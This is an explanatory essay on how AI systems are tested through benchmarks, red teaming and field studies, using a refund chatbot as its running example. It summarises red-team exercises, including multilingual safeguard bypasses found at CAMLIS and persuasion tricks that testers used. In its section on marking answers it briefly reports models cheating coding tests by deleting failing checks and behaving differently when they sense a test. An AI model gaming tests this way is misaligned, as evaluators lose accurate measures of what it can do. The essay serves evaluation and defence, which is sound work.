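# How the testing of AI models depends on where they are used and on what kinds of input they take

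## Three kinds of test and the question each answers

AI evaluation is the testing of AI software to find out what it can do, how it goes wrong and how it affects its users. Developers test before release and often afterwards, and buyers, regulators and academic researchers run their own tests. Most of this work takes one of three forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the software fail or break its rules. A field test is a study of people using the software for its ordinary purpose, in real or realistic conditions, usually after release.

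"Software" here can mean either a model or a system, and it matters which one the testers examined. A model is the trained network itself. A large language model, for example, takes in text and produces more text, but on its own it has no access to a shop's returns policy or a customer's order history. A system is the whole product a person uses, made up of the model and its instructions, filters, documents, tools and interface.

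Suppose an online shop builds a refund assistant on a language model. The shop writes standing instructions (refund unworn goods within 30 days, pass anything over £200 to a member of staff), connects the order database, adds a filter against abuse and puts a chat window on its website. The same model could also be used in a homework tutor or a pharmacy's help line. Some of the assistant's mistakes will come from the model, which may misread a double negative. Others can arise only in the whole system, so testers who examine the model alone will miss them. For example, the database may return the wrong customer's order, which the model then repeats.

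### What goes in, who acts, what comes out

A benchmark for the refund assistant might hold 500 written queries, each paired with the correct decision under the shop's policy. The assistant answers the queries, and a program checks its replies against the correct decisions and calculates a score, such as 91% correct. No customers take part. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes most benchmarks for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) as posing one question and taking one reply. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade the replies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the procedure to a student sitting an exam. From the score, the shop can see what the software can do on these queries and compare two models on equal terms.

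A red team starts from a list of forbidden outcomes and some rules of engagement. For example, the assistant must never refund an order that does not exist or give out another customer's address. The testers may be specialists, members of the public or programs that generate thousands of attacks. They improvise, lying, pleading, claiming to be the manager and changing tactics when a trick fails. They produce transcripts and a list of the tricks that worked. A single success answers the question of whether anybody can make the system fail, but a week without one leaves it open.

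In a field test, participants use the system for a task of their own or a realistic one. For example, customers try to return their own shoes. The researchers collect the conversations, and can also learn whether people understood the reply, acted on it or rang the shop anyway. Schwartz and colleagues want such studies to run over several sessions, across days or weeks, because people change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Field tests show what happens when people use the system, most of them without trying to break it.

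The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a research programme on the same division. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) calls the three levels model testing, red teaming and field testing, and NIST (2025) has reported on a first pilot that combined them. "Model testing" is a little misleading, since NIST's automated scripts test whole applications.

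### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in language technology were arguing about a closely related distinction thirty years ago, when their software translated manuals and searched libraries. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) set out a framework for testing such programs in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, and they published a book with the same title in 1996. They separated intrinsic evaluation, which judges a system against its own objective, from extrinsic evaluation, which judges it by its function in the place where people use it. They used the term "set-up" for the system together with that place and its people.

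One of their examples, machine translation, shows that whether a criterion is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what the tester counts as the system. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop summary of a talk by Karen Spärck Jones, reproduces the example. If the system is the translation program alone, the quality of the translated text is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can tidy up that text is an extrinsic one. If the system includes the editors, the intrinsic criterion is how fast the program and editors together produce a finished translation, and the extrinsic one is whether the result is good enough for, say, a scientist skimming foreign journals.

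In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, the 1994 summary of the framework, Spärck Jones imagines a program that teaches architecture students to plan houses. She classes a study of whether students learn faster with the program as intrinsic, even though it sounds like a test of real-world effect. Her reason is that the study tests the students and the program together, and the purpose of that combined set-up is fast learning.

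Later authors use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" more loosely. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, a 2017 review, gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. Testing whether the reports are correct and readable is intrinsic, and testing whether they help the crew make sound decisions is extrinsic. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for describing tests of human–AI systems, applies the terms to a writing assistant. Measuring how people's style, productivity and satisfaction change when they write with it is extrinsic. Asking users to rate its features is still intrinsic, because involving people does not by itself make a test extrinsic.

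In 1994 Spärck Jones also discussed language software that had no single purpose, which developers meant to build into many different products. For such general-purpose software, she wrote, intrinsic evaluation is "of limited value", and testers need extensive extrinsic evaluation in a variety of environments. Software with no particular job has no particular objective to be scored against, and success in one job is weak evidence of success in the next. Her conclusion still holds for present-day language models, which are far more general than anything she had in mind.

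Spärck Jones had grown more impatient by the time she wrote *Automatic language and information processing* (2001). She asks the reader to imagine someone searching for documents on modern laser printing. Two relevant documents contain nearly the same passage. One search engine ranks document X fifth and document Y tenth, and another ranks Y fifth and X tenth. By the tenth result, the standard measures give both engines the same score. But the person searching has read different things by then, and may find that the second document adds almost nothing. The score treats each document separately and leaves out what the reader has already learned. Her advice was "Don't look at the system, look at its role." She credited laboratory tests with helping to give search engines a solid core, but complained that researchers kept chasing small gains in the score after the larger uncertainty had moved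 elsewhere.

Benchmarks are usually intrinsic evaluations, and field tests are usually extrinsic. Red teaming is hard to classify as either, because testers check whether the system follows its own rules, which is intrinsic, but do so by acting out a way somebody might really use it. CSET therefore groups red teaming with "contextual" evaluations, which also include studies that compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

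### Constructs, validity and the setting of use

A test can measure something other than what its users want to know. Evaluators call the ability or property that a test is meant to measure its construct. The shop's construct might be "applies the returns policy correctly". If all 500 queries copy the policy's wording, a model could score well by matching phrases rather than by applying the policy correctly.

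Some constructs are too broad for any single test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. A truthfulness benchmark measures only whether the statements in a model's output are true. To learn whether people believe the false ones, evaluators have to study people, and to learn how far those statements spread, they have to study the wider systems through which people share them.

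External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. The assistant that scored 91% on tidy queries may do worse with a customer who buries the order number in a long story. CSET warns that safety tests in particular measure stand-ins for the real danger. Testers can't carry out a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helps, so they measure whether it gives accurate information or shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack.

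Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best, or worst, performance. A model may do far better with worked examples, a calculator and several attempts than with the question alone, so a low score can result from too little effort by the testers. Similarly, a red team will usually find fewer successful attacks in an afternoon than in a month.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. If the shop lets customers upload a photograph of a broken kettle, the assistant can misread the picture, and someone can try to fool it with one. A text benchmark contains no pictures, so its score doesn't measure either problem.

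The setting of use, which many authors call the deployment context, is the users, tasks, stakes, surroundings and connected systems among which an AI system works. Schwartz and colleagues at NIST take their definition from ISO 9241-11, a usability standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), which divides the context of use into users, goals, tasks, resources and environment. They count the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings as environment, and they note that the context can include a product's dependence on other products. For the refund assistant, the users are customers, some of them angry and some writing in a second language. Their goal is to get their money back, their task is to explain what went wrong, and their resources may be only a phone and a partly remembered order number. The environment includes the payment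 system. If the assistant is given the power to send money without a human's approval, the setting changes even though the model stays the same.

### Decisions that benchmarks cannot support

Weidinger and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, several universities and elsewhere, argue that people now use static benchmarks (tests whose items stay the same) for decisions that such tests cannot support. Developers cite benchmark scores when they decide to release a model and when they advertise it. Outside critics, public purchasing guidelines and policy debates also rely on them. But the scores cannot reliably show how a system will perform in a different field or for a different group of users, because a change in the data or the surroundings can change the result. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, a 2021 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues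 that they cite, reports in its title one such gap between test results and behaviour in use.

They also cite a count by Rauh and colleagues, which found that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people and AI interact, and fewer than 10% considered wider context. That count is nearly three years old. The paper as a whole argues from examples and does not measure how often a benchmark has led a buyer or a regulator to the wrong decision. It credits benchmarks with helping researchers work toward the same goals, and Schwartz and colleagues at NIST call benchmark testing invaluable while a model is under development. The dispute is over the later use, in purchasing decisions, of scores that helped engineers choose between two versions of a model.

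Weidinger and colleagues look to medicine and transport for a better arrangement. Drug companies test a medicine in stages before it reaches the public, and afterwards doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects to a common database. Such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and an adjusted dose for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Information gathered after release can also improve the tests done before it. If monitoring showed that programmers often misunderstood working code written by a model, developers could start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it works.

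The paper acknowledges that the comparison with drugs is imperfect. A medicine has a stated purpose, whereas developers of generative AI deliberately leave its purpose open. The same input can also produce different outputs, and people may form attachments to a chatbot over months that a short trial would miss. These differences make testing in realistic settings more necessary but also more expensive.

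### What testing costs

Even benchmarks can now be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges. The open models also took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Researchers could run older tests such as SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, on a laptop in a few hours.

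Tests that involve people cost more still. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the common methods on cost, speed, reproducibility and validity. It rates scoring by fixed rules as very cheap, very fast and perfectly repeatable, with low to medium validity. It rates live comparison, in which different users get different versions of a product, as very high in validity but very expensive, months long and hard to repeat. These ratings are rough judgements, not measurements, but they explain much of why benchmarks dominate. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) adds that a proper extrinsic evaluation is often not feasible for an academic laboratory.

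Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. They suggest starting with the highest-risk settings, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with systems that affect the most vulnerable people. In August 2026 NIST published draft guidance called the TEVV-Athlon framework, which UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes as a four-stage method for designing tests around a system's risks and objectives. The public comment period ran until 6 October 2026 (NIST, 2026).

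Ranking uses by risk shows that a hospital's diagnostic assistant should be tested before a shop's refund assistant when testers are scarce. It does not show how much of each kind of test a given use needs, how to divide a budget among benchmark items, red-team hours and weeks of field testing, or when to stop.

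## Benchmarks: what a fixed set of questions measures

Two official guides to running benchmarks appeared in 2026. NIST published a draft of the first, AI 800-2, in January and took comments on it until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the second, *Best Practice*, in July. It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test other people's models, usually with benchmarks that somebody else wrote. It builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft.

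Neither guide is compulsory. They largely agree on the order of work, which the shop's refund assistant can illustrate.

### From a decision to a set of questions

Evaluators should start by writing down the decision the test will inform. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises them to ask who will make the decision and which results would change it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network, reports this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the shop will buy the assistant regardless of its score, it doesn't need to pay for the test.

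The decision also determines which mistakes matter. The network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing good candidates should measure how many of them the software finds, while one with too many interviews should measure how many of the software's picks are good candidates. The shop similarly has to weigh refusing valid refunds against paying invalid ones, but a single accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally.

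The shop then has to define the construct, which is the ability it wants to test. "Applies the returns policy correctly" is too loose, so the shop has to spell out what counts as correct and what the test leaves out. It should also score the parts of the task separately, because an assistant may be good at deciding whether shoes count as unworn but bad at counting 30 days from a delivery date, and the overall score won't show which part it gets wrong.

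Evaluators choose items only after that. The network tells them to survey existing benchmarks, read some of the items themselves, and record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or only something related to it. The items should vary, so that one quirk of wording doesn't affect them all, and their difficulty should suit the models under test. A human score on the same items helps, since 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how people do. Evaluators can calculate roughly how many items they need to detect a difference of a given size, though detecting a rare harm can require far more items than an ordinary comparison between models.

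A benchmark can easily measure something related to, but different from, what its makers want to study. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests, worked with NIST's AI centre on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, its makers wanted to study how much a language model could help a novice with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The benchmark has 600 questions. Models generally get about half of them right, and the best get about two-thirds. These scores measure the models' knowledge of chemistry rather than how much they would help a novice, who might not be able to follow a correct answer, let alone carry it out in a laboratory.

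DualChem's research lead was surprised that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. But the network treats studies of human "uplift", which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help, as a separate kind of test. NIST is also writing separate guidance on uplift, and opened a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November 2026.

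### Best-case and typical performance

The protocol is the full procedure for a test: how evaluators word the instructions around each item, which settings they give the model, how many attempts it gets and how they mark the answers. The network wants the marking to be identical for every model. It is less strict about the instructions, because wording that works well for one model may work badly for another, and the second model's low score would then be poor evidence of what it can do.

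How much evaluators should help the model depends on the decision the test will inform. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement among the network's members that some tests should measure best-case performance and others performance under expected use. If a government wants to know whether a model could help somebody attack a power station, the testers should try hard to draw out that help, because a serious attacker might spend weeks finding the right instructions. They may let the model reason for longer, and they may switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them. The shop wants to know what its customers will get, so it should test with the instructions and filters it plans to use, at a cost per conversation it is willing to pay.

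A best-case score in a sales brochure overstates how well the product usually performs, and a typical score in a safety report can understate the danger. Elicitation also matters when measuring typical performance, since the shop would presumably fix a badly worded instruction before letting customers use the chat window.

A model's score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each of four independent attempts. Under pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, it will score about 94%. If all four attempts have to succeed, it will score about 6%. The first figure is relevant to attackers, who can fail three times and still succeed. For a customer who asks only once, the relevant figure is 50%.

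Evaluators who adjust the instructions until the score rises, and then report the score on the same items, have fitted the instructions to those items. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate groups: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% to be used once, at the end, for the reported score. For the shop's 500 queries, that could mean 5, 375 and 120. The network offers these shares as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need as large a share for tuning.

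Other settings that seem minor can also change the result. Different companies may run the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The model's answers can vary even when evaluators set its randomness to zero. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, reports that NIST considers the choice to allow internet access particularly consequential, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

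### Marking the answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer or check whether a refund came to £40. When a second language model grades longer answers, the network wants evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who automate marking are tempted to measure whatever a machine can mark. For the shop, they might test the refund decision but not whether the assistant explained it clearly, because that is harder to automate.

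Evaluators then need to read some of the transcripts, because a score can be wrong in ways that the total doesn't reveal. A model may lose marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format or for refusing a harmless question. It may also cheat on a coding test and get full marks, for example by deleting the checks that its code fails or by finding a solution file left on the test machine. Reading can't catch everything, because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, even if the transcript shows no sign of it.

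Finally, evaluators have to combine the marks for individual questions into one score. When NIST tested a model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it reported the mean score across tasks, which differs from the method used for the benchmark's official score. Two published scores for the same model on the same puzzles can therefore differ without either being a mistake.

### Accuracy on these questions, and on questions like them

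A score of 85% can measure two different things. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's February 2026 summary of a document called AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the particular items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider population of similar items. The shop wants to know generalized accuracy, because no customer will ever send its test queries.

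Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly on a single attempt. For a benchmark of $n$ items, benchmark accuracy is the average over those items:

$$A_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Generalized accuracy is the expected value of the same probability when somebody draws an item at random from the wider population $Q$:

$$A_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim Q}\,[\,p_i\,]$$

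The usual estimate of both is the same number, the average mark. What differs is the uncertainty. If the question is only about these items, the uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, because it may get an item right today and wrong tomorrow. If the question is about all similar items, there is also the luck of which items got into the benchmark. With $k$ attempts at each item, the standard errors (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) are:

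$$SE_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{k}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{gen}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the variance of the marks on item $i$ across its attempts, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ item averages.

Suppose the shop tries 100 queries ten times each. The assistant gets 80 of them right every time, 10 wrong every time, and 10 right on five attempts out of ten, for a score of 85%. The queries' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is 0.32 divided by the square root of 100, or 3.2 percentage points. For benchmark accuracy, only the ten queries with mixed results contribute, and the standard error is about 0.5 points. Going two standard errors either side of 85% gives rough 95% intervals of about 84% to 86% for accuracy on these 100 queries and about 79% to 91% for accuracy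 on refund queries in general.

The two standard errors also have to be reduced in different ways. With a single attempt at each query, the standard error for generalized accuracy would have been about 3.6 points, so the nine extra attempts reduced it very little. Using four times as many queries would halve it. Holding queries back for tuning makes the standard error larger, because fewer are left for the final test. At a score of 91%, with one attempt per query, it is about 1.3 points on all 500 of the shop's queries and 2.6 points on the 120 kept for the final test.

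Using the wrong formula can mislead a buyer. NIST found that evaluators who apply the simple $s/\sqrt{n}$ formula to benchmark accuracy get confidence intervals that are too wide. It also notes that two models may differ significantly on the items in a benchmark without differing significantly on the larger population of questions those items represent. For example, a rival assistant could be reliably better on the shop's 100 queries without the shop being able to be confident that it would handle next month's customers better.

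The second formula assumes that the items resemble a random draw from the population. If the shop's staff wrote 100 neat queries, the interval covers other neat queries, and adding more attempts won't extend it to messy ones.

### What a mixed model adds

NIST recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. "Model" here means a statistical equation. A simple version for several language models answering the same questions is:

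$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \alpha + \beta_m + r_i, \qquad r_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that language model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. The term $\alpha$ is a common starting level, $\beta_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $r_i$ is the easiness of question $i$. The easiness values are assumed to follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\alpha + \beta_m$ is 2, the language model has an 88% chance of answering an average question correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one with $r_i = -2$.

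NIST tried the method on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler calculations did, with similar central estimates. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, and evaluators can check some of these against the data.

The estimates of difficulty may be more useful than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. The reason may be that people and language models struggle with different things, or that the labels were poor to begin with, and NIST does not rule out either.

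The method can also distinguish between two kinds of failure that produce the same score. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were fairly consistent on any one table question, and some of those questions were much harder than others. They were less consistent when given the same logic question again. For a refund assistant, the first pattern would mean that certain kinds of customer regularly get a wrong answer, which the shop could look for and fix. The second would mean that a customer could get a different answer by asking again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research into the reliability of AI agents, makes the related point that accuracy alone is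 not enough.

NIST says that AI evaluators rarely use mixed models, though some researchers do. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own term in the equation, so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as separate pieces of evidence. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses the method to compare language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, and finds no significant difference for four of the language models. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The paper also defines the outcome as the yes or no answer itself, so two language models could answer yes equally often and still disagree about which papers deserve a yes.

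### Faulty questions and leaked answers

All of these statistics assume that the answer key is correct. The key was often wrong for the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most quoted tests of programming ability. The benchmark gives a model real bugs from open-source software projects, and a program runs a set of checks on the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that reject correct solutions.

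That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who wrote only correct repairs could be marked wrong on all of them. Gains above roughly 84% may therefore come partly from luck, or from a model's knowledge of the particular repair that the checks require.

Models may well have knowledge of that kind, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which evaluators call contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include public benchmarks and discussions of their answers, so a model may remember an answer it is supposed to work out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer worked as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI also audited a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro,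 in 2026 and found problems there.

Faulty checks lower scores and contamination raises them, by amounts that can differ from one model to the next. The standard error reflects neither problem, so the calculation would have produced a reasonable-looking interval around a score that no longer meant very much.

### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the tasks to the model and its answers back to the test. Suppose a testing organisation runs one model twice on the same puzzles. The model scores 60% with a plain harness that works the same way for all developers' models, and 97% with a harness that has features the model's developer designed for managing the context, the material the model can use as it works.

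Both scores are sound, but they measure different things. The lower one is better for comparing models, because giving one model its own harness would make the comparison unfair. Someone who plans to use the model with its developer's features may learn more from the higher one. Each score measures a model together with a harness, so a headline that named only the model would leave out the harness, which made a difference of 37 points. AISI lists how to test whole systems as an unsettled question.

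A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better. In the example, the model scores well below the top with the plain harness and almost at the top with the other, so saturation can depend on the harness. The network points out that a benchmark that is too hard is no more useful for comparing models than one that is too easy. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, appeared in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, which left very little room for their scores to differ.

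### Keeping the questions secret

The obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep the questions hidden. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed in which data providers supply an unpublished data set and a task, and developers submit models for NIST to test on it. Every model is tested on the same data and scored the same way, and NIST plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The data stay out of any model's training set, and data owners who could never release their data publicly can still find out how models perform on them.

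AITE is small so far, having opened with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomic data and events in video. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. In its *FAQs*, it warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Secrecy protects benchmark accuracy from leaks, but generalized accuracy still depends on how well the hidden items represent those outside the test.

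DualChem's makers also held back data because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, Scale's head of policy told FedScoop. Some test data is only partly secret. NIST notes that "semi-private" puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 may have reached a limited number of third parties.

The drawback of a hidden benchmark is that outsiders can't look for bad items, as they can with a public one, so faulty marking could go uncorrected for years. According to AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute believes evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on chemical weapons or working tricks for defeating safeguards. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided that someone independent of the benchmark's makers can inspect the hidden items.

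### What NIST thinks benchmarks are good for

According to Smith's summary of the draft of AI 800-2, NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective where judgements are subjective, conditions keep changing or people take part in the task. It also thinks benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. That is true, but those organisations are also the least able to read transcripts and audit an answer key. NIST asked for comments on when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of test.

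A benchmark can test only part of the refund assistant's work. It is the right tool for checking whether a £40 claim made 12 days after delivery qualifies under the policy, because that question is structured and the answer is easy to verify. When the shop extends its returns period for Christmas, however, somebody has to rewrite the items. A benchmark can't establish whether an angry customer found the reply fair, because only the customer can judge that. Nor can a fixed list of questions imitate a customer who is lying about the shoes and changes the story when the first version fails.

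## Red teaming: testing by trying to cause failure

A red team can play the customer who lies about the shoes. The name comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop version in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Security specialists later borrowed the term for teams that attack an organisation's computers, with its permission, to find weak points before criminals do.

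Microsoft's AI red team was formed in 2018 and began by looking for security flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work up to October 2024, when it had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Those products are now old, but the team's methods depend little on them.

### The harm, the attacker and the access

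The shop's red team begins with its list of forbidden outcomes. In the Microsoft team's experience, starting from the possible damage and working back to how somebody could cause it is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of known tricks. The damage depends on what the model is used for as well as on the model itself. The same language model could help with short stories or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a patient's summary could hurt somebody.

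The team then decides what kind of user to imitate. A teenager experimenting with the system will probably give up sooner than a fraudster with a hundred accounts, so a trick that takes three days to work out matters only if the shop expects fraudsters. The team can also imitate innocent users. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when somebody has worked to extract it.

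The version of a model that the red team should get depends on the purpose of the test. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, assesses what new models could do if misused. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers "frequently" gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it could provide useful information about them, and someone may later find a way past the refusal.

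The shop, by contrast, needs to have the whole assistant tested as customers will use it. A model tested without its filter might produce insults that the filter would have caught, and some faults lie outside the model. In a video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated component, separate from the AI model, that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources.

Wen et al. (2025) describe how the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute tested an assistant it had built for its own staff using OpenAI's models. In November 2024, the institute brought in 42 people from universities, industry and government to test whether the assistant complied with copyright.

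Testing safeguards requires wider access. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Testers who can examine each safeguard separately can work out which one stopped an attack. But they also know far more than an outsider would, so a successful attack doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

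### From the first success to the repair

The right testers depend on the harm being tested for. The US Defense Department ran a pilot on language models in military medicine with more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. They found over 800 vulnerabilities, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). A tester without medical training could easily miss a dangerous dose. For the refund assistant, a former customer-service worker who knows the excuses customers give may be more useful than a mathematician.

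Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods of searching for failures often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require access to a model's internals that commercial products don't provide. Their most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system.

Once an attack works, the team has to repeat it, because a language model may answer differently next time. Suppose a tester gets an undeserved refund from a shop's chatbot by telling it a story about a lost parcel. If the story works again in 10 of 50 new conversations, the shop has a serious problem, but if it never works again, the tester may just have been lucky. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

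How bad a failure is and how often it happens are separate matters. An address leak that happens once in 50 conversations may deserve attention before the parcel story, because the shop can absorb a £40 loss but can't make a leaked address private again. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that ordinary security flaws are usually easy to reproduce, explain and grade. Harmful content is harder to grade because people disagree about what counts as harm, so graders need a detailed written policy.

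At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They don't insist that an organisation fix everything, but they consider red teaming without some such process to be for show.

The retest should include honest customers, because a filter that blocks every mention of a lost parcel would stop a customer who lies about one but also turn away people whose parcels really are lost. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models in what it calls break-fix cycles.

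### Public exercises and the CAMLIS report

Most people who can run a large red-teaming exercise work for the developers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues for inviting the public to take part. A developer's own testers may know too much about the product, come from similar backgrounds and look for the harms the developer has already listed. Several of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public exercises, so they are not neutral, but their criticism of relying on a developer's own list of harms is reasonable.

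The non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run a red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days, in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's media regulator on another exercise, to look for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Kennedy and colleagues report that this exercise supplied data for building new benchmarks.

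In September and October 2024 it also ran an online round for NIST's ARIA programme. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia.

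According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days on the CAMLIS exercise and found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of the systems they attacked. These systems included Meta's Llama language model, the Anote platform, a security product from Robust Intelligence and Synthesia's video avatar generator. Llama's safeguards against helping would-be terrorists failed in several languages other than English, and other systems gave out personal data or guidance on cyberattacks.

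In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a tester with a doctorate in the humanities observes that ordinary language was often enough to get past the safeguards, though it took some rhetorical skill.

The testers also had to judge whether they could use AI 600-1, NIST's list of generative AI risks, to plan attacks. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague. A tester told to provoke a vaguely defined harm can't tell when to stop, and two testers may classify the same reply differently.

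The report was never officially published. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so this explanation rests on WIRED's sources. A later post on the humanities scholar's blog, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never appeared and notes that WIRED covered the exercise in August 2025. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four owners of the systems could learn from the attacks, but other developers with similar weaknesses had to wait for press coverage.

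The figure of 139 doesn't show how many attempts failed, how serious the successes were or how they were divided among the four systems. The military pilot had more testers and different targets, so its total of more than 800 doesn't show that medical uses of language models are more fragile than office software.

### People and programs

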